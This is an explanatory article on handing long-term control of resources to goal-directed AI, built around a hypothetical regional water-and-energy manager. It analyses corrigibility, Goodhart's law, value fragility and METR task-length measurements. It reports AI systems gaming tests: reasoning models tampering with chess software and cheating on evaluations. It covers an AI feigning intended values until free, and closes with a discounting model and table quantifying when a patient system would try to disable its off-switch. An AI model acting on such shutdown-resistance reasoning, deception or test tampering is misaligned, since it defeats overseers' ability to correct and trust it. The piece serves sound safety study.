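# Delegating the long-run management of resources to goal-directed AI

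## What is handed over, and to what kind of system

Delegating the long-run management of resources to AI means giving an AI system a goal and lasting authority over something valuable, such as a fund, a fishery, a power grid or a national economy. The principal is the person, institution or public the system acts for. Delegation happens whenever the system makes a class of decisions that the principal would otherwise make. People usually deal with a bad manager by noticing the damage and dismissing the manager. AI safety researchers study these arrangements because that remedy may fail when the manager works faster than its overseers and has a mandate that lasts beyond their lifetimes.

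The elected council of a region of three million people could give an AI system authority over the region's water, energy and public investment fund for a hundred years, a term that nobody voting for it would expect to outlive. The system would set reservoir levels, sign supply contracts, open and close power plants, and buy and sell the fund's assets. The council would write a charter that gives the system the objective of raising residents' average income over the century, with a heavy penalty for every hour in which the water or power supply fails.

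Four features make this arrangement risky, and they can vary separately. The first is the scale of the resources. If the system mismanages a fiftieth of the region's savings, the region has a bad year, but the same mistake with the water, power and savings together leaves it little to recover with. The second is the horizon, meaning how far into the future the system tries to shape outcomes. A system with a one-day horizon releases water to meet tomorrow's demand, while one with a century-long horizon might impose decades of rationing to refill an aquifer, and the council would not learn for decades whether that was wise.

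Breadth of authority matters because a system can use its powers in one domain to get around limits in another. If the council caps the price of water, a system that also runs the fund can buy the farms that own the water rights. It also matters whether the council can take the authority back. If the council can in practice dismiss the system every January, a hundred-year mandate is closer to a hundred one-year mandates, apart from any irreparable damage. But a formal right of dismissal is of little use if, after thirty years, no human remembers how to run the grid.

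Ordinary institutions accept some of these features. A pension fund manager handles large sums over decades, but has narrow powers and trustees who can fire him. An automatic dam gate may run for fifty years, but it makes only one kind of decision. The regional manager is at the risky end of all four features.

In 1960, before any machine could be trusted with the long-run management of resources, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in an article on automation that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they start it, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to machines far more capable than people and to the "cosmic endowment", which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever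 reach, given the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. Writers on delegation discuss the endowment because whoever directs its use, human or machine, would settle far more than the future of one planet.

### Advisers, tools and systems that pursue outcomes

The region could use AI in its waterworks as an adviser, a tool or a goal-directed system. An adviser answers the council's questions, such as what a second dry winter would do, and leaves people to act. A tool solves one problem that somebody has fully stated, such as finding the cheapest release schedule for the week given the reservoir levels and the forecast. A goal-directed system chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome and adjusts when obstacles appear.

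Suppose a main pipeline bursts. The adviser does nothing until someone asks. The scheduling tool returns a new schedule, or a message that no schedule meets the demand. The goal-directed system looks for another way to keep the taps running. It hires tankers, buys water from the neighbouring region, and cuts off a paper mill. If a regulation stands in the way, it looks for an exemption. Looking for ways around obstacles makes the system useful as a manager, but it also causes trouble, because the council put some of those obstacles there on purpose.

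Goal-directedness comes in degrees. *AGI safety from first principles*, an essay series on how advanced AI might come to hold power over people, breaks it into six abilities:

- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones;
- consequentialism: it ranks those courses by the value of their outcomes;
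- scale: its choices respond to effects that are distant in space and time;
- coherence: its parts work together towards the plan it judges best;
- flexibility: it changes the plan as circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these. A satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic is slightly consequentialist. A system that answers questions could be very capable and still lack planning or consequentialism. But the regional manager could hardly do its job without planning, scale and flexibility.

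Whether highly capable AI will be goal-directed by default is an open question. *AGI safety from first principles* argues that it may not be, because the traits that make a system goal-directed do not automatically come with intelligence. Training has to select for them, so a model might one day answer questions that no human can answer and still have no aims of its own. The case for goal-directedness is that systems trained in rich, open-ended environments do better if they plan ahead, and that a system is worth more to its users if it can work out unaided how to reach a broad goal. This case seems stronger for delegation, because a council looking for a system to run its utilities for a century would want goal-directed traits.

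The system may pursue something different from what the residents care about. The proxy objective is the objective the system is given or learns, as a stand-in for what the principal values. The charter covers income and outages, but the residents also care about a wetland upstream, villages staying where they are, and having a say. Any gap between the proxy objective and what the principal values, whether from omission or distortion, is a value specification error.

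The goal "given to" a system may differ from the goal "learned by" it. *AGI safety from first principles* distinguishes a system's design objective, which is what its developers selected it to do well at, from the goals the system ends up with. An agent that always earned reward in training for accumulating resources might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible, and pursue it in the region whatever the council wrote in the charter. Goals learned on small, short tasks may also extend to larger ones. Evolution never selected humans for caring about the distant future, yet some people work for results centuries away. A system could similarly act on a longer horizon than the one its developers trained it on. The essay acknowledges that how learned goals generalise is speculative, but the possibility means that a carefully drafted charter cannot by itself settle which goals the system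 will pursue.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

A trust handoff puts AI systems in a position where they could seriously harm the principal if they chose to. A programmer makes a small one by letting a coding agent write most of a program, because the agent could plant a security hole that the programmer would never find. A large one happens when the AI regional manager controls the dam gates, the grid and the computers that guard both.

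In a decision handoff, AI systems make the actual decisions, even if a human formally approves them. The same programmer makes a small handoff when he stops thinking about how to organise the files and accepts every suggestion that is not plainly absurd. The council might have made a large one by the charter's twentieth year. It still votes on each annual plan, but whenever councillors objected in the past, the system explained why they were mistaken and they came to agree, so objecting only caused delay. They no longer object, and the council now approves whatever the system decides.

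A principal can rely on an AI manager without letting it make the decisions. The manager might, for example, operate a dam's gates strictly on a council's orders. The principal may have good reason to stop there. A charity's board may be certain that a candidate for chief executive is honest, would follow every instruction and would leave when asked, and still not want her to run the charity, because her appetite for risk or her idea of its purpose differs from theirs. It is harder to hand over the decisions without relying on the manager. A council that adopts every recommendation is exposed to bad ones, even if only human engineers can operate the gates.

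Critics find the term "trust handoff" vague. A company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, and the shareholders spend little time watching them, but few people would say the shareholders have handed over trust, because employees have so many incentives not to do it. Without an agreed threshold, nobody can show that a prediction of trust handoff by a certain year was wrong. Two people may also appear to disagree about whether a handoff is inevitable when one means any automated economy and the other means a reckless surrender of control. One critic would rather ask how much oversight remains, how good the checks are, and whether power is held by one AI system or by many that compete.

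Those questions are better for comparing two arrangements, and they suggest treating trust handoff as a matter of degree instead of a single event. The term is still useful because, unlike "human in the loop", it covers what the system could do if it disobeyed. A developer can promise that people will make all the important decisions without addressing that. In the region, engineers can investigate how much damage the manager could do before somebody closed the gates by hand.

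In *AI #196*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) described a public dispute in November 2026 over "Handoverism". The dispute is about the larger question of whether people who build very powerful AI can avoid handing power to it.

### Three meanings of alignment

A vendor who tells the council that its system is "aligned" could mean any of three things.

The least demanding requirement is that the system does not work against its principal. A system that manages a council's reservoirs, for example, would not deceive the council, sabotage the waterworks or try to seize control. It would report the true reservoir levels even when they reflect badly on its planning. It might still drain a wetland, without ill will, because its charter puts no value on wetlands.

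A corrigible system accepts correction, replacement and shutdown by its principal. It also helps these to work, which is a large part of corrigibility. A corrigible manager keeps the manual controls in repair and warns the council if a shutdown order would leave one pumping station running. It stops when the council sees the first dry hectare and tells it to. A corrigible system may still be strongly goal-directed. *AGI safety from first principles* allows that a highly goal-directed AI might never seek influence if its goal were to remain subordinate to humans.

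Only the third meaning is full alignment, in which the system matches the principal's considered values closely enough that it could safely be left in charge without later correction. Considered values are what the residents would want after learning the facts and thinking them over, including when they face new trade-offs. A fully aligned manager would have spared the wetland without being told to. It would also have to deal well with wishes in the charter's seventieth year that nobody had imagined in the first.

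Alignment and corrigibility don't always occur together. A system with excellent values might resist a shutdown that it judged to be a mistake. A corrigible system with poor values might do little harm as long as somebody competent is watching. Five years of obedience are therefore decent evidence that an AI manager follows orders, but weak evidence about how it would act if nobody were left to give them. A council that keeps a working off-switch can manage for a time with a system that is less than fully aligned. People disagree about how much misalignment is acceptable in that case, and about whether any lasting delegation should wait for full alignment.

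### How much work AI systems can do alone

The best-known measurement of unaided work by AI is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated chart from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The point where the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's "time horizon". "Task length" would be a less misleading label, because the figure expresses the difficulty of a task in human working time and does not measure how far ahead a system's aims lie or how long the system can run.

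The length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has risen steeply. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the rise from 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In an update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These late-2026 figures are second-hand and should be treated with caution.

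The measurements are noisy at the high end. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

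In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on a 50 per cent success rate does not address reliability at all. This is a serious objection if the system is to manage a water supply. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of about 16 hours and an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of about 4 hours. The average also describes individual tasks poorly. On tasks near GPT-5's measured limit of a little over two hours, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) states more cautiously that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour.

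The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR designs them to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and bases its human times on how long they take a newcomer without background knowledge of the project. Results from real workplaces are lower. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46 per cent of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

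Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take newcomers to a project, and an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference still leaves a factor of three or four, so the chart probably overstates what agents can do on the job. The company data still show rapid improvement.

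The results most relevant to the region's council concern judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of the new tests in the November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Success at both tasks is hard to check automatically, and developers find such work harder to train for with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind recent gains in coding and mathematics.

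A council could give an AI system authority over a waterworks for a century even if the system can complete only short tasks. Much of running a waterworks consists of small jobs, and METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A system that can manage a day's work could in principle issue release orders for a hundred years, though simulations of long-running management test this more directly than coding tasks do. Someone would still have to judge periodically whether the orders were serving the residents, and in the November tests the models were weaker at that kind of work than at coding.

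## How errors in the objective become losses

The regional manager will probably not leave the wetland and the villages as they are while it makes people richer, even though the council might expect it to leave alone whatever its charter omits. It can turn the wetland's water and the villages' land into income.

### Values that the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically. A list of L numbers describes the world, one for each attribute that the principal values. True value, U, increases with every attribute. A resource constraint, C ≤ 0, rules out states that would need more than the world can supply. C also increases with every attribute, so once resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

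The principal can change the world only through an AI system. The system receives a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes, where J < L. It then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy reaches its maximum. The model assumes nothing else about how the system works, so the results apply to any method that can reach that maximum.

According to Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. Suppose the wetland were still above its floor in that state. Even a system with no hostility to wetlands could shrink it slightly and use the freed resources to raise income slightly. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the earlier state was not final.

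Theorem 1 does not prove that anyone is worse off. If geology keeps the wetland at nine-tenths of its present size whatever the system does, the residents lose little and may gain a good deal of income. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the outcome could still be optimal.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. For every level of true value, however low, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. A large enough change in any direction therefore leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings the principal down to any chosen level or below it.

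The proof reuses the trick from Theorem 1. Because the acceptable set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the system can raise the score by shifting a little from an attribute the proxy omits to one it includes. The highest score overall therefore lies outside the acceptable set, and a system that continues until it reaches that score has to leave the set.

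A small gain in the proxy can come with a large loss of true value. Suppose the region has two units of water to divide between its towns and its wetland, and true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two amounts, a common way to represent diminishing returns. An equal split gives a value of 0. If the proxy counts only the towns' term, the system drains the wetland. True value is about −3.9 when the wetland has 0.01 units left, and about −6.2 when it has 0.001. Going from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the proxy by less than 0.005 and lowers true value by about 2.3. The possible loss is unbounded, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the wetland dries out.

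Unlimited loss is not guaranteed if the floors are too high, or if attributes can replace one another at a constant rate without limit. Suppose true value is the sum of two attributes and the constraint limits that same sum to 10. The system can push one attribute to 1,000 and the other to −990, and the principal is no worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that either diminishing returns or rising costs are enough to rule out such cases, under some technical conditions. Most things people care about seem to have diminishing returns, so the second exception probably applies to few real cases.

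Attributes sometimes support each other. If the wetland filters the towns' drinking water, a system that pursues only income has a reason to protect it, at least until a filtration plant becomes cheaper. The model excludes this by assuming that every attribute uses up resources. It also assumes that the system optimises a fixed proxy as far as possible. The same paper proves that the principal can gain if the system leaves the attributes the proxy omits unchanged, or if the principal keeps revising the proxy.

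### Why early success proves little

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks online content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, their squares can add up to at most 100, and the proxy counts only the first two. The same arithmetic fits the region if the attributes are income, reliable supply, the wetland and a say in decisions. The illustrative numbers below start from a region that is rather poor but has a healthy wetland and lively local politics.

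| Stage | Income | Supply | Wetland | Say | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best feasible state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the best | 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Nearly done | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first trades are good. Cutting the wetland from 6 to 5 frees 11 units of resources (36 minus 25), while raising income from 3 to 4 takes only 7. Giving up the last unit of wetland raises income by only 0.07 of a unit. The system passes the best state the region can reach and continues, because it can still raise the proxy by 4.1 points.

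True value stays above its starting level of 18 until the proxy reaches about 13.4, nine-tenths of the way from 6 to 14.1. A survey of everything residents value, taken at any point during that stretch, would show them better off than before the manager arrived. So early success is no evidence that further optimisation is safe. Repeated surveys would show the decline after the midpoint, but only if the council could measure the wetland and how much say residents have, and such things are often left out of an objective because they are hard to measure.

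In this example the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero, so true value never drops below 14.1. The region ends up about a fifth worse off than it began, which is bad but survivable. Unlimited losses require a value function more like the logarithms above, which fall without limit as the water runs out.

### Goodhart's law and the case for a limit

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the table, the proxy is a good guide to true value up to the best feasible state and a bad one after that.

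The law has a statistical version that does not depend on omitted attributes. Suppose the regional manager scores investment plans with a forecasting program, and one plan in ten thousand triggers a bug that enormously inflates its score. If the manager compares ten plans, the chance that any of them triggers the bug is about one in a thousand, and the winner is probably a good plan. If it compares a million, about a hundred trigger the bug, and it picks one of those, whose true value may be quite ordinary. The program is equally accurate in both cases, and only the number of plans compared differs.

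Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, build on recent theorems about when errors in an objective lead to losses. The proxy score is the true value plus an error, and only the candidates with the highest scores are considered. The effect of selecting harder depends on whether the true value or the error has the heavier tail, meaning that it takes extreme values more often. If the true value does, harder selection keeps helping (the "benign" case). As the error's tail gets heavier, the link between score and true value among these candidates disappears (the "weak" case) and then turns negative (the "strong" case), so further optimisation lowers the true value. In some strong cases, expected true value falls without limit.

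Maier and colleagues describe two kinds of error that contribute to these losses. Developers cannot write down everything they want, and training does not produce a system that fully satisfies what they did write down, because data, computing power and model size are all finite. The second kind would remain even with a perfect objective. In one of their examples, an AI agent in a boat-racing video game learned to circle endlessly and collect points without finishing the race. Another example involves reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained them to follow instructions. When told to beat a strong chess program, these models often tampered with the game's software to register a win.

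On this basis, the paper argues for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. To find the point at which optimisation turns harmful, developers would have to know the tail of the error distribution, and therefore the true goal in mathematical form. If they could write that goal down, they would not need a proxy. The paper concludes that developers should stop early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's size so that it cannot optimise past a certain point.

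The premise about ignorance is convincing, but less follows from it than Maier and colleagues claim. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of probability distributions. They call the strong case a plausible default because errors can grow along many dimensions that the proxy leaves free, which is a reason for worry but not a proof. The proposal is also hard to apply if nobody can locate the breaking point, because nobody can then say how large a safety margin has to be. A limit low enough to be surely safe might rule out systems that do a great deal of good. In the table, a limit set at a proxy score of 7 would have been safe but would have forgone half of the possible improvement.

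### Could a model test for extinction?

Some writers on AI risk consider losses much larger than a drained wetland. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, define "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme leads to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The hypothesis covers only goals pursued to the extreme, and does not predict that anyone will build a system that does this.

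One argument is that attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to ground in physics. An imperfect goal would give a system reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since almost anything can serve as a resource. Enough disruption would kill people, who depend on their bodies and their environment. Restricting the system's actions would not help if it were powerful enough, because it could work through people and institutions, build copies or successors, dismantle the restrictions, or do something nobody had foreseen.

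Testing this by experiment would be reckless, so a theoretical model would be useful. Kovarik and colleagues ask what such a model would have to contain, and they explain their method with an example. Alice has aimed a rocket at the Moon, and Bob tells her it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model cannot settle their disagreement unless it includes the Moon's motion, however accurate it is otherwise, and a crude model that includes this motion might be enough.

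By the same reasoning, a model for assessing the extinction argument cannot treat concepts such as "harm" or "happiness" as basic, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. It must be possible to modify or dismantle nearly everything in the modelled world, and some outcomes must represent human extinction. The model must also include at least one feature that could let the system get around restrictions: other agents that react to it, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are physical parts of the world, or events that its designer did not know were possible. Finally, someone must have tried to make the model reasonably realistic.

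A theorist also needs a model simple enough for experts to find near-optimal strategies and prove they are near-optimal. Each of the other conditions makes that harder. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the dynamics behind extinction risk may be undetectable with current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

The model of omitted attributes does not meet these conditions. It treats the wetland and the residents' say as basic quantities that the system raises and lowers, and it places the system outside the world that the system changes. Theorem 2 is good evidence that incomplete objectives can cause very large losses, but it is weak evidence for or against extinction. A sceptic's toy model in which everything turns out well is no better evidence on that question.

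### Values that are slightly wrong

Even if the council redrafts the charter to mention everything the residents value, some of it will still be slightly wrong. Value fragility is the claim that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values produces a future of little value, judged by the right values.

The claim goes back to *Value is Fragile* (2009), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagines a mind with almost all human values but no dislike of repetition, which might replay one superb experience until the end of time. A second mind values the feelings that come with discovery, love and friendship but does not care whether the discoveries and relationships are real, so it produces only the feelings. A third cares about everything except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody experiences, although Yudkowsky is not sure that such a mind is possible. He writes,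 "A single blow and all value shatters," but adds that only some blows would have this effect.

Yudkowsky has no objection to a future full of strange beings with incomprehensible interests, but he thinks it would come about only if something carried human values forward, including the human taste for variety. He argues that an intelligent being would not necessarily get bored, because human boredom is an accident of evolution. An efficient optimiser would explore for as long as exploring was useful, and then keep using the best option it had found.

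In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) looks for a formal argument behind the examples, and the closest he finds is a form of Goodhart's law that deals with extremes. Within a limited range of options, those that score well by slightly wrong values tend to score well by the right ones too. An extreme optimiser searches a far larger range, where this correlation may break down. If it does, the state that scores highest by the wrong values is no better by the right ones than a state picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to anybody.

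He illustrates this with the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison to the railway map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it makes no difference which train a passenger takes, because the lines run together. Further out, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, since its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. He also notices that it applies to people. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday matters with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with endless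 repetition of a perfect experience. If any difference in values is fatal, most people's ideal futures are nearly worthless by one another's standards, and the argument would count against handing the future to almost any human as well as to an AI system.

Value fragility, the claim that narrowly missing the right values would ruin the outcome, is easy to confuse with the claim that people or systems with slightly different starting views would still disagree after thinking everything through. Either claim can be true without the other. Councillors who quarrel about the wetland today might all reach the same values after long reflection, even if those values were fragile. Or they might never agree, yet find each other's ideal regions quite pleasant. This matters for delegation because an AI system that reflected as people do might correct a small initial error by itself if reflection converges.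 If reflection does not converge and value is also fragile, small initial differences could lead each side to a future that the other considers nearly worthless.

### What fragility depends on

The examples assume extreme optimisation. A system that wants only paperclips is bad for people even when it makes little effort, but its goal is not a slightly wrong version of human values. A better test is a system that tries to be helpful and honest but has a somewhat distorted idea of honesty. If it does ordinary work in ordinary ways, it will mostly behave as a properly honest system would. It would cause trouble if it searched widely for the world that is most "honest" by its distorted standard.

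It is uncertain whether powerful systems will search like that. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens humanity's survival. She points out that no real system can maximise a goal perfectly, because doing so is computationally impossible. She imagines systems that reliably tidy a house or run a company without looking for strange new ways to reach their goals. If strong maximisers tend to cause serious damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, buyers also have a reason to prefer milder systems. Grace acknowledges that this incentive is weaker when other people bear the damage. It would also be weaker for the council, which would be buying a manager partly for its ability to find new ways to reach its goals.

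The size of the loss also depends heavily on whether the system's values are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources bring twice the value. A system with linear values puts everything into the use that yields the most value per unit. If it rates one use at 1.01 and another at 1.00, the second gets nothing. A one per cent error in the ratings can therefore leave the residents with nothing they value, if they care only about the second use. With logarithmic values, the same system would divide the resources almost evenly between the two uses.

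The loss also depends on how the principal's values scale with resources. Suppose a system devotes one per cent of all resources to things that people care about. If human values are linear in resources, people get one per cent of the attainable value. If returns instead diminish so steeply that the first ten-thousandth of the resources brings half the attainable value, then under a simple saturating curve the same one per cent brings about 99 per cent of it. This is reassuring only if people get some share. It is less reassuring if even one of the system's aims is linear, because the system will keep devoting resources to that aim after more resources would add little to the others.

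The last assumption is that one agent dominates. It is unclear why a world of competing AI systems would be safer if none of them had quite the right values, though many people feel it would be. If the systems divide the resources, and one makes paperclips while another makes staples, people are no better off than with paperclips alone. The systems might also strike bargains that make them act like a single agent with blended goals. But rivals may prevent each other from going to extremes, and competition could leave room for humans to keep a share. Two competing managers in the region would protect the wetland if one of them valued it or if the residents still had something to bargain with, but not merely because they were competing.

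### How close is close enough?

Grace objects mainly to the word "slightly", because Yudkowsky's examples remove one component of value altogether, which she compares to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory makes that kind of mistake, and a person trying to write down human values from memory might too. A machine-learning system trained on many photographs rarely does, and instead produces faces that are a little wrong all over but still look like faces.

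The four-attribute example supports her distinction. Suppose that the proxy, instead of dropping two attributes, overweights income and supply by a fraction e and underweights the wetland and the residents' say by the same fraction. True value at the proxy's maximum is then 20/√(1 + e²). An error of 10 per cent in every weight reduces true value by about half of one per cent from its maximum, and an error of 50 per cent reduces it by about 11 per cent. True value falls to 14.1, as before, only when e reaches 1 and the wetland and the residents' say count for nothing. Small errors do little harm here because true value is nearly flat around its peak. The example shows that "slightly wrong" and "missing a piece" can have very different consequences even under full optimisation, but it does not refute fragility, because true value would not be flat around its peak with linear values and a straight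 budget line.

Grace adds that human values span a region, because people differ from each other and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how a period of reflection went. An AI system whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than some other human in charge. Nobody knows how close to the region a system must come. More training data should bring it closer, but Grace acknowledges that a system that understood its situation might pretend to have the intended values until it was free to act on different ones, which could be very far from human values.

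Critics object to the comparison with faces because a generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser would look for the most face-like image possible. When researchers adjust an image to excite some part of a neural network as strongly as they can, they often get noise and odd patterns that no person would recognise. Defenders reply that nobody has to use a model that way, and that a face generator produces a normal face when asked for the image at the centre of what it has learned. Both observations seem correct, so Grace's analogy is reassuring about a manager that acts as a good manager typically would, but much less so about one that searches for whatever scores highest on its learned idea of good management.

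### A hard case from population ethics

Grace also says that she cannot describe a slight difference in values that would be disastrous. One possible example comes from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with how many people there should be and how well off they should be. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. The critical-level view differs only in subtracting a positive constant c from each person's welfare before adding, so a life that is worth living but falls below c makes the world worse.

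With a fixed number of people, both views rank every option the same way, because the constant shifts all the totals equally. The council could watch a manager look after the existing residents for decades without learning which view the manager was following. The difference appears when the manager's decisions affect who will exist, and a civilisation settling other planets would make such decisions on a very large scale.

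In a simple model, a system has R units of resources for creating lives, and a life that receives r units has welfare √r − 1, so it needs more than one unit to be worth living. The system can support R/r lives. On the total view, the best choice is 4 units each, which gives R/4 lives with a welfare of 1. On the critical-level view, it is r = 4(1 + c)², where c is the critical level. If c is 1, each life gets 16 units, which gives R/16 lives with a welfare of 3. The table shows what share of the attainable value, as judged by each view, remains when the system acts on the other.

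| Critical level c | Critical-level value kept if the system follows the total view | Total value kept if the system follows the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 1 | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | −300% | 56% |

At a critical level of 0.1 the mistake hardly matters, as Grace would expect. At 1, a future that is ideal on the total view is worth nothing on the critical-level view, and at 2 it is much worse than an empty universe. The opposite mistake does less damage, because a future with fewer, happier lives keeps more than half of the total value in every row. In this model, a principal who could not decide between the views would therefore lose less by giving the system the critical-level objective. A different link between resources and welfare would change the figures.

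Whether a critical level of 2 is a slight error depends on how the error is measured. It changes the formula only a little but has large consequences, and philosophers who accept a critical level disagree about where it lies. People who ask whether value is fragile therefore need to say what kind of distance between values they mean. Two sets of values can be close together in a textbook, or in the way an AI system represents them, and still lead to very different outcomes.

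In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue more broadly that a future nearly as good as the best one possible is a narrow target. They think a society could be rich, free and peaceful and still lose most of the attainable value through a single serious moral mistake. One of their reasons is that the value of a future may behave like a product of several factors, so that a low score on any one of them makes the total low. If there were five independent factors and a society achieved 80 per cent on each, it would get only 33 per cent of the maximum value.

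The argument also applies to futures that people run themselves, so it does not by itself favor human managers over artificial ones. It also depends on how far the factors that make up value multiply together. A principal who thinks that a rich, free and peaceful world already has most of what matters will consider a much wider range of objectives good enough.

The region's charter sets residents' average income as the objective, which implies a position on population that the council probably hasn't noticed. A manager in charge of water and energy prices can raise that average by making the region too expensive for poorer families, and their departure would count as progress under this proxy.

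## What a long horizon adds to the danger

All the losses described so far could also happen over a short horizon, since even a manager on a one-year contract could drain the wetland. A century-long mandate adds two problems. It gives the system a reason to stay in operation and gather resources, almost regardless of its objective. It also puts the results that matter most to the council too far in the future for anyone to use them to train or check the system.

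### What shutdown costs a patient system

Suppose a system gains one unit of whatever it values in every year it operates, starting now. The discount factor, γ, is the weight it gives to a benefit one year later relative to the same benefit now. If γ is 0.9, next year's unit counts as 0.9, the following year's counts as 0.81, and the total over an endless future is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 units. Now suppose the council has a chance p each year of shutting the system down permanently. Next year's unit then counts as γ(1 − p), and the total becomes 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If p is 1 per cent, the total falls from 10 to 9.2 when γ is 0.9, but from 1,000 to 91 when γ is 0.999.

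The last column of the table covers the case where the system can try to disable the off-switch permanently, but the council shuts it down at once if it fails. The column shows how likely success must be before the attempt is worth making.

| Discount factor | Value with no risk of shutdown | Value with a 1% yearly risk | Share lost | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 8% | 92% |
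| 0.97 | 33 | 25 | 24% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 91% | 9% |

The council is equally lenient in every row. The impatient system would resist only if it were nearly certain to succeed, while the most patient one would resist even if the odds were about ten to one against success.

A council might choose a discount factor close to 1 to be fair to people who are not yet born. An annual factor of 0.9 gives a resident's welfare in fifty years about half a per cent of the weight of the same welfare today, which seems unfair. But a factor close to 1 also means the system loses more by being shut down, because it gives more weight to what the system could achieve in later years.

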